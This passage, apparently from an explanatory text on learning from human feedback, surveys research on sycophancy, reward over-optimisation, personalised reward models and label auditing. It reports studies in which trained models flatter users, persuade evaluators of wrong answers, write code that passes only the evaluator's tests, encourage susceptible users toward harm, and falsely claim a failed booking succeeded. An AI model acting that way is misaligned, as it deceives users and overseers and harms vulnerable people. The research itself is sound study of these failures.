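Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups. For each such pair, they take the log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when this average is positive. It is not enough for raters to favour the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing drafts with one correction. They choose each of the first nine drafts 55 per cent of the time, but the tenth recommends something dangerous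 and they choose it only 5 per cent of the time. The log odds are 0.2 for each of the nine and −2.9 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.11 and the agreeing drafts score lower on average than the correction.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. If they are right, systems that learn from their users' own ratings would be especially prone to the bias.

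The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training has none of these, and the errors of a finite reward model could strengthen or weaken the predicted drift.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false view. They derive the smallest λ that keeps agreement from rising above its original level, and show that, of all policies meeting this condition, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the policy from ordinary RLHF. In the example of the two drafts, λ is 0.2, which cancels the gap and leaves flattery at its original share. A policy that was sycophantic before RLHF would stay so. The correction also needs a detector that recognises agreement, including tacit agreement, and a way to tell which user views are false. If the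 detector is imperfect, optimisation would tend to favour answers that it misclassifies. They did not train a model with the correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

Researchers measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with the user. To each question, they added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user. They then had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, while the factual answers scored higher for most prompts.

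They then tested the predicted direction with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward model tended to score agreement higher, and fell on the others. This was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers. But they had measured the reward model's bias on answers from a different model, so the result does show that the bias carries over from one model's answers to another's.

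Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so even a tiny difference in score can have a large effect. If a model flatters in 10 per cent of its answers and the flattering ones always score slightly higher than the rest, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will be flattering 81 per cent of the time.

### When the reward model departs from its raters

So far, we have assumed that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly. In practice, it makes errors of its own, which a policy can also exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later work still builds on their experiment.

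In one study, researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters because human comparisons are expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but after a point the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, which is called reward over-optimisation.

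Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The gold score followed two simple curves, with constants a and b that depended on the proxy:

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

On the first curve, the gold score peaks at a distance of a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. On the second, it falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

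Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both were normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising by about half as much as the proxy's score. Since it fell, at least some of the errors must have been of another kind, such as errors on unusual answers that the policy learns to produce.

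Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given distance from the original policy the gold score was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

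The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. It is less clear how the effect changes with the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied dataset size but found no clear law.

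Over-optimisation is a different fault from the one in the flattery example. Gao and colleagues' gold model is correct by definition, so their experiment shows what happens when a proxy reproduces its raters' preferences inaccurately. In the flattery example the proxy reproduces those preferences exactly, and the policy still flatters in 88 per cent of its replies. Collecting more comparisons would therefore reduce over-optimisation but not the flattery.

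### How much people favour agreement

The assumed preference of 55 per cent is a plausible size. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons between answers that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced the choice. A single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

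Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects. As Anthropic trained its model Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise a text that the user said she liked, and to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the mistake less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so that step cannot have caused all of it. Shapira and colleagues' theorem allows for mixed effects, because whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the prompt and on what the original policy tends to write.

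Sharma and colleagues also compared corrections of 266 common misconceptions with persuasive answers that agreed with the user. The test was severe because they had chosen each agreeing answer as the most convincing of 4,096. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers who judged the same kind of pair usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

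Those crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who had a stake in the answer. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to affirm the user's actions or not to. People who talked to the affirming version came away about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

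They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A second experiment, in which another 804 people read answers to invented dilemmas, found the same 9 per cent difference. If a developer had trained on these ratings, the chatbot that left people less willing to apologise would have earned the higher reward. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so the experiments show that the feedback was biased but not that training amplifies the bias. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation and might have judged the advice differently a month later.

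### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This may have happened in a product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

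The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

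A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than a frank one, and users' thumbs score it 0.3 higher. If the thumbs count for a fifth as much as the primary signal, the total gap is −0.04, and with τ at 0.1 a policy that starts out even will flatter 40 per cent of the time. If they count for three fifths as much, the gap is +0.08 and the figure is 69 per cent. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.)

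OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and none of those that could hold up a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company went ahead. Such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they had much the same weakness as the new training signal.

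In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Both accounts come from the company responsible. In the fuller one, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not released an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The episode is good evidence that users' satisfaction can keep developers from noticing that a model is sycophantic, but weaker evidence that training on users' thumbs ratings made this model sycophantic.

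### Measurements from 2026

Later measurements suggest that the problem did not end with that update. In the version of their study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, even the least sycophantic model did so far more often than people. One person asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

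The human answers came largely from Reddit and professional advice columns, which may be harsher than good advice should be, so frequent affirmation is not always an error. A stricter test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In the 2025 version of the study, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases on average. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to newer models.

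In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested 13 openly available versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, which have only learned to continue text, to finished releases. Base models largely did not give up a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models dropped firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

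This fits the idea that later training causes the habit, but it does not show that preference comparisons in particular are responsible. Later training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, and the written answers used there might also teach a model to give in politely. Yao and colleagues also found a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin, so one explanation is unlikely to cover all sycophancy.

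A single sycophancy score is hard to interpret. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations where a user put pressure on a model. A program that read only the text of the answers identified the mode just 57.8 per cent of the time, but the three modes were completely separable inside the model, so a correction that suppressed one might not affect the others. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five ways in which researchers measure sycophancy, and objected that none of this research examines whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

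### Answers that persuade the rater

Besides agreeing with the user, a model can win approval without being right by getting better at defending its wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes models better at convincing real people of wrong answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of such work had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers compared people's judgements of each model before and after RLHF. They used two reward models for reading, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between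 chatbots. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
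| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. To keep the comparison fair, the last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests people thought of. In one example, its program passed all the tests that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent, but its error was easy to find.

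When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The imperfect reward was therefore probably the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Depending on the task and reward, between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, so the bias is mostly shared and adding evaluators would not average it out. The models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more of the errors.

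Lang and colleagues' theory predicts something close to this for raters who see only part of an outcome. In three minutes, an evaluator can read the whole argument but cannot check all of it against the passage.

### Users the policy can recognise

A policy that learns from hired raters usually has no information about who will judge a given answer, so it can exploit weaknesses that raters share but not those of one person. But a user who rates her own conversation has usually revealed something about herself in it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what a policy does with that information.

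The formula for the optimal policy weights the answers to each prompt separately, so a prompt that reveals the type of user gets its own optimum. Suppose 98 per cent of users choose a flattering answer over a frank one 30 per cent of the time, and the other 2 per cent choose it 90 per cent of the time. If the prompts do not distinguish the two groups, the pooled share is 31 per cent, and a policy with τ at 0.1 almost never flatters. If the prompts do distinguish them, the policy is still frank with the large group, but that group's good judgement no longer protects the small one, which the policy flatters practically every time.

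Williams and colleagues trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, with another language model playing the users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people who were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some simulated users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while still advising everyone else properly.

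This model scored about the same as before training on two standard tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. A general benchmark contains few prompts, if any, that resemble those of the susceptible users. Even if it included such prompts in proportion to these users' share of the population, and the model failed all of them, the average score would drop by no more than two points.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In another setting, the model was supposed to book tickets with a tool that kept failing, and users could not see the failures. The model learned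 to claim that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped these false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The experiment used simulated users, whose feedback was cruder than real people's would be. The written descriptions of gullible users may also have made them unusually easy for the model to recognise, although the researchers report that the result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. It is unknown how many real users would reward harmful encouragement, but in the experiment one in fifty was enough, provided the conversation contained some clue that let the model recognise them.

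## Fitting one person on purpose, and testing for overfitting

A model that can recognise its user may also serve her better. Suppose the clerk trains another filter that only she will use, for her private email. She decides what matters in her own inbox, so a filter that copies her unusual tastes works as intended and has not overfitted to her.

She still wouldn't want the filter to copy every label. She ranks a gardening newsletter above messages from her cousin because she enjoys it more. She files a letter from her insurer under "can wait" because she thinks her policy runs until June, though it ends in May. One evening, tired after work, she marks every invitation as unimportant. The filter should learn that she likes the newsletter, but it shouldn't learn from her mistake about the policy or the labels she gave when she was tired.

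To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether she would give the same label next week, and whether she would give it if she knew the facts. She would rank the newsletter the same way in both cases. She would keep misfiling the insurer's letter until she checked the policy, but she might regret the labels on the invitations by morning. The labels alone aren't enough to answer either question, so a personal filter also needs repeated judgements and outside information.

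### A model of what one person believes

Judging whether a claim is true is a hard case for personal models, because a user can be wrong about facts in a way she can't be about her own tastes. In *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each participant to predict which tweets about Covid-19 that person would call accurate. They imagined the model could, for example, prompt a user to reconsider before sharing a post she would probably doubt.

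Each participant judged three feeds of 26 tweets. The first feed supplied training data for two identical models. During the second feed, one model predicted each judgement and retrained on the answers, but hid its predictions from the participant. During the third, the other model did the same but showed its predictions. The researchers assigned tweets to the second and third feeds at random and unlocked only four at a time, so that participants could not correct the worst predictions first.

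Among the 50 people whose models retrained properly, judgements matched the model's predictions 65.6 per cent of the time when the predictions were hidden and 74.7 per cent when they were visible, a difference of two or three agreements per feed. The predictions influenced participants even though each model had learned from that participant's own judgements and participants knew it was meant to imitate them. When such a model retrains on the new judgements, its own predictions serve as evidence, which is the double use of data that Daee and colleagues tried to correct.

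The hidden feed always came before the visible one, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference. The figures also compare participants' judgements with their models rather than with the facts, so they do not show whether the influence made those judgements worse.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report that the influence grew over time, but their method may have produced some of that growth. They compared each final judgement with the predictions of every earlier version of the model, including versions from the first feed, where participants saw no predictions. Only predictions that participants saw could influence them, so later versions would show a larger gap even if the influence on each tweet stayed the same.

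Participants had to explain at least three judgements in each feed. On the tweets they explained in the third feed, they agreed with the visible predictions no more often than they had with the hidden ones. Writing a reason may have made them think again, and they did change their answers more often on the tweets they explained. But they chose which tweets to explain and tended to pick those they felt sure about, where a prediction would have had less effect.

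Some participants did not want a model of their own beliefs. One wrote that if the tool were based on what they felt was right, "the AI will cater to that, and I don't necessarily want that". Six argued that there is one objective truth or that experts should make the assessments.

Satisfaction surveys may not reveal this kind of influence. In an experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser that tailored its advice to the user's context changed people's decisions. They rated its influence on them higher (an average of 5.20, up from 4.46), but their ratings of its quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not change significantly.

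A shared model can do more widespread damage than a personal one. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), members of groups judged news stories with the help of one AI credibility label, and the groups' accuracy fell well below 50 per cent when the label was wrong. Personal models make different mistakes for different people, so they are less likely to lead everyone to the same error, unless their users already share a false belief.

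### How much weight one person's labels deserve

A personal model has another problem at the start, when it has only a few labels from its user. If it relies on those alone, it will learn her slips as tastes, and if it ignores them, it will treat her like everyone else. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

estimate for one person = w × her own average + (1 − w) × the population's average

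w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of labels she has given, σ² is the variance of the noise in one label, and τ² is the variance of true tastes between people. (This τ is unrelated to the penalty in RLHF.) As an estimate of her taste, the population's average has an expected squared error of τ², and her own average has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The formula weights each average in inverse proportion to that error.

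Suppose tenants score replies from 0 to 10, and the model needs to estimate how much one tenant likes detailed replies. The average across tenants is 5, τ² is 0.25 and σ² is 1. If her first five scores average 6, w is 0.56 and the estimate is 5.56. If her average is still 6 after 50 scores, w is 0.93 and the estimate is 5.93.

| Scores from the tenant | w | Error of the population's average | Error of her own average | Error after pooling |
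|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.019 |

Pooling is most useful when the two averages are about equally reliable, which here means after about four scores.

These errors are averages over all tenants, and pooling produces larger errors for people with unusual tastes. If a tenant's true taste is one point from the population average, her expected error after five scores is 0.26 with pooling and 0.20 without it. Pooling her with people who resemble her, such as other tenants who read replies through a screen reader, would reduce the added error if the association knew which group she belonged to.

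The formula also assumes that the noise in each score is independent. Suppose a tenant's mood shifts all her scores in a session by the same amount, and this shift has a variance of 0.3 across sessions. If she gives all 50 scores in one evening, w should be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.3 + 0.02), or about 0.44, instead of 0.93. If she spreads them over ten evenings, the mood term shrinks to 0.03 and w rises to 0.83. A personal model should give much less weight to 50 labels from one evening than to 50 from several weeks.

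Partial pooling does not remove a stable factual error. If the clerk scores damp too low every time, the formula treats her low scores as a preference and gives them more weight as they accumulate. When two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, so the model should estimate one answer for everybody, preferably from experts or records of what happened.

### Reward models for individual people

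A reward model has to estimate a person's preferences across many kinds of reply, and a single average cannot describe them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, extend the idea of partial pooling to this case. Their method works as follows:

1. A neural network called an encoder reads several comparisons that one user has made.
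2. It summarises them as a probability distribution over a vector, a list of numbers that describes her preferences.
3. The reward model scores each reply using both the reply and a vector drawn from that distribution.
4. Training rewards correct predictions of her choices and penalises distributions that depart from a prior, a starting distribution common to all users.

The penalty has the same role as 1 − w. It tends to keep a user close to the common starting point unless her comparisons give good reason to move away. The method needs a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no other information about her, such as her age or politics.

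Comparisons show only differences in score, and Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards could have very different scales for different users. The model would therefore be optimised much more strongly for some users than for others. They solved this by replacing each reply's raw score with its predicted probability of beating other replies.

They tested the method on language data with simulated users. In one test, one user always preferred the more helpful of two answers and the other always preferred the more honest one. The personalised reward model predicted 74.75 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 49.84 per cent for an ordinary one. With four types of user, the figures were 61.49 and 53.48 per cent.

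These gains are probably larger than ordinary data would show, because the researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed. When two equally common types of user disagree about every remaining pair, a single ranking can be right only half the time. The simulated users in the test also belonged to the same types as those in training, so the experiment shows that the method can recognise a familiar type from a few comparisons, but not how well it would serve a person who fits none of those types.

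Later methods describe the user in words or examples. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) presents a method that guides the reward model with a persona. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests whether a language model can predict one real person's judgements from examples of that person's earlier judgements. As a control, it gives the model examples from other raters instead.

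| Examples given | Harmlessness, person's own | Harmlessness, other raters' | Helpfulness, person's own | Helpfulness, other raters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.445 | 0.496 | 0.456 |
| 8 | 0.501 | 0.460 | 0.525 | 0.483 |

Prediction was about four points more accurate with eight examples of a person's own judgements than with eight of other people's. For harmlessness, however, the much simpler method of always guessing the person's most frequent label was slightly more accurate than the language model, at 50.2 against 49.0 per cent on the same items. For helpfulness, the language model was clearly better, at 52.7 against 46.4 per cent.

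The majority label of three raters matched an individual's label far more often, 79.8 per cent of the time for harmlessness. But that majority includes the individual's own label. At least two of the three labels must match the majority, so the average match rate across the three raters could not have been below 66.7 per cent. The comparison still suggests that other people's answers to the same question can be very informative, but a model has no such answers for a new question.

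A model can also imitate a person without judging as she does. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) studies AI "twins" that hold conversations for their owners and then predict whom the owners would like. Giving a twin its owner's style of speech did not improve its predictions. The owner's past ratings contained useful information, but a twin given them in its prompt stayed too close to them instead of combining them with what happened in the conversation. Each test person had only one to three past ratings, so the experiment cannot show what a longer history would add.

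### Combining models of individuals

Models of individual labellers can also help when a decision affects many people. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to predict each labeller's judgements separately. A developer then decides how many seats on a jury should go to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly draws labellers to fill those seats, predicts how each would judge the case, and averages the predictions for each jury. The final result is the median of these averages.

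Suppose clerks trained under the old rules would rate a report of damp 3, while those who know the current rules would rate it 7. A jury with nine clerks from the first group and three from the second averages 4, while an even split averages 5. An ordinary model would also weight the groups, but implicitly, because whichever group supplied more labels would have more influence. With a jury, the developer has to choose the weights openly and can defend them, while MaxMin-RLHF builds in the rule that the worst-off group decides.

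The jurors are only predictions. If the data contain three labellers from a group, a system that gives the group six seats will rely heavily on those three people, and their individual mistakes will count for more. The predicted jurors also cannot discuss the case or look up the current rules, so a jury made up entirely of clerks from the old group would still give damp a 3.

### A test in four steps

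The association can check its filter for the different kinds of error in four steps.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Train on some people and test on others | Tastes and mistakes of individual trainers | Mistakes that everyone in the sample shares |
| Keep a test set that users never see during training | Gains that come from chasing a displayed score | Mistakes that users make without seeing any score |
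| Repeat some questions later | Noise and passing moods | Stable beliefs that are wrong |
| Check factual labels independently | Factual errors, including shared ones | Errors that the checkers share, and differences in taste |

For the split by person, clerks who supplied training data and clerks who didn't should label the same new messages. Then a difference in the filter's accuracy between the two groups can't come from one group having harder messages, a problem Geva and colleagues had to deal with. The number of people matters more than the number of labels. If accuracy varies between clerks with a standard deviation of 6 points, an average over five new clerks has a standard error of about 2.7 points, even with thousands of labels from each. A gap of 2.8 points, like the one for InstructGPT's labellers, could easily be due to chance. With 40 new clerks, the standard error would be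 about 0.9 points.

A personal model needs a different version of this test, because it should fit its user better than it fits other people. The developer gives the model a few of a new person's labels and tests it on the rest, then repeats the test after replacing those few labels with somebody else's. If the result is just as good, the model has not learned anything specific to that person. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* recommends this control for any personalised twin, along with a simple baseline that has the same information, including past ratings.

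Users should label the held-out test set without seeing the model's predictions, or the labels may partly reflect those predictions, as they did in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' third feed. Developers should also use the test set sparingly, since it loses its value once they adjust the model to it.

The repeated questions also supply variance estimates for partial pooling. Half the average squared difference between a person's two scores for the same message estimates the variance of the noise. If this estimate is 1.0 for repeats within a session and 1.3 for repeats a week later, the extra 0.3 is a reasonable estimate of the variance that moods add, provided the person has not remembered their earlier scores or changed their mind.

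Repeats also show how accurate a personal model could be. The ChatGPT users repeated 68 per cent of their choices. If they picked their favourite with a probability of 0.8 every time, a perfect model would predict 80 per cent of their choices. If they had firm preferences about some pairs and none about others, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, it would predict only 68 per cent. A model that reached 75 per cent might therefore already be close to the limit.

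Independent checks are expensive, so the association would probably check only a sample. Suppose the clerk mislabels everything about damp, which makes 12 per cent of the labels wrong. A random sample of 20 labels has about an 8 per cent chance of missing the problem. If the mistake affects only 1 per cent of labels, that chance rises to about 82 per cent. The checker must also know the current rules.

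### Finding the labels that do the damage

Some methods can suggest which labels to check first. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models with the help of a small set of trusted comparisons:

influence of a label = −(gradient of the trusted loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the label's loss)

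A gradient lists how a loss changes as each of the model's adjustable numbers changes. H describes how sharply the training loss curves, and therefore how far the model would move if the label were given more weight. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

Suppose a simple model gives every report of damp the average of its training labels, which is 4, while the trusted score is 7. Giving more weight to the clerk's label of 3 would move the model's score further from 7, so her label has a harmful influence. Giving more weight to a colleague's 7 would help. But if the clerk had supplied the trusted score herself, it would be 3, and the method would flag her colleague's correct label instead.

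Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. In one version, they reversed 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another, 4.17 per cent to favour sycophantic ones. They measured detection by the probability that a randomly chosen reversed label scores as more harmful than a randomly chosen unreversed one, where 0.5 is chance. The method reached 0.8 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that score each label. It also beat two language models that judged the answers directly.

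A detector that scores 0.711 still raises many false alarms when biased labels are rare. A detector of about that quality could catch 60 per cent of the 626 planted sycophantic labels while flagging 30 per cent of the other labels. It would flag about 4,700 labels in total, only 8 per cent of them sycophantic. The labels it ranks highest should include a larger share of sycophantic ones, so an auditor would do best to start with those.

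The researchers did this with the unaltered data. They used trusted comparisons that favoured short, helpful answers to find the 100 labels with the most harmful scores, then asked people to judge those labels again. The reviewers considered 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. They considered 38 of the flagged labels correct and called the other 15 ties, so deleting everything the method flags would also remove many good labels. The researchers thank two people for this work, and these reviewers may have had their own preferences about answer length.

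About 50 trusted comparisons were enough for the method, but they must resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took them from another dataset, the detection score fell to 0.620. The choice of trusted comparisons also determines what counts as bias. A rater who sincerely finds long answers more useful will look biased if the trusted set favours short ones. The clerk's own considered labels could serve as the trusted set for matters of taste in her private filter. The association's filter would need labels from somebody who knows the current rules.

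In a second experiment, Min and colleagues used influence scores to correct a rater's priorities. They simulated an expert and a non-expert who saw the same qualities in each answer, such as correctness and length, but weighted them differently. Using the scores to adjust the non-expert's weights raised agreement between the two by 15.8 percentage points. A real trainee might also misjudge the qualities themselves. The clerk, for instance, gives urgency as much weight as anyone but does not recognise that damp is urgent.

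### Why users' impressions are a poor test

The clerk's own judgement of whether her filter is getting better can be unreliable, although asking her would be much easier. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments that show how unreliable such judgements can be. In all three, the system was right 80 per cent of the time in every round and never changed, although the researchers told some participants that it was learning from their feedback.

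In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a system had supposedly marked human faces. Some only said whether each result was correct, while others also redrew the wrong boxes. People who redrew boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than the others did. Whether participants believed it was updating made no significant difference. On average, participants estimated its accuracy as lower after the third round than after the first.

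Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but they report neither effect as statistically significant in their results. For estimated accuracy, they give a p-value of 0.050, although their test statistic corresponds to about 0.057. An earlier study by the same researchers did find both effects, so the idea remains plausible. They suspect that people remember errors better after spending time correcting them.

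The second and third experiments used extracts from history and computer science textbooks, with 144 crowdworkers in one and 94 students in the other. The system named the subject of each extract and listed the five words that contributed most to its decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also edited the list of words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or trust. In both experiments, participants rated the system as more accurate in the last round than in the first.

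Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the kind of feedback explains the difference. A face is either in the box or not, so redrawing a box corrects an obvious mistake, while choosing the most relevant words lets people bring the system closer to their own way of thinking. But the tasks also differed in their material and in how much the system explained. The chance to shape the system cannot be the whole explanation, because participants who gave no feedback on the text also believed the system was improving, and they may have just got used to its reasoning.

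An impression of progress can also be correct. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study, 35 of 54 participants said that their personal model had improved at least moderately, and the hidden models did become better at predicting people who could not see their output. But the clerk cannot tell from her impression alone whether her filter has improved. She may stop training it because she has grown used to its mistakes, or go on long after it has stopped improving because correcting it has made her notice every error.
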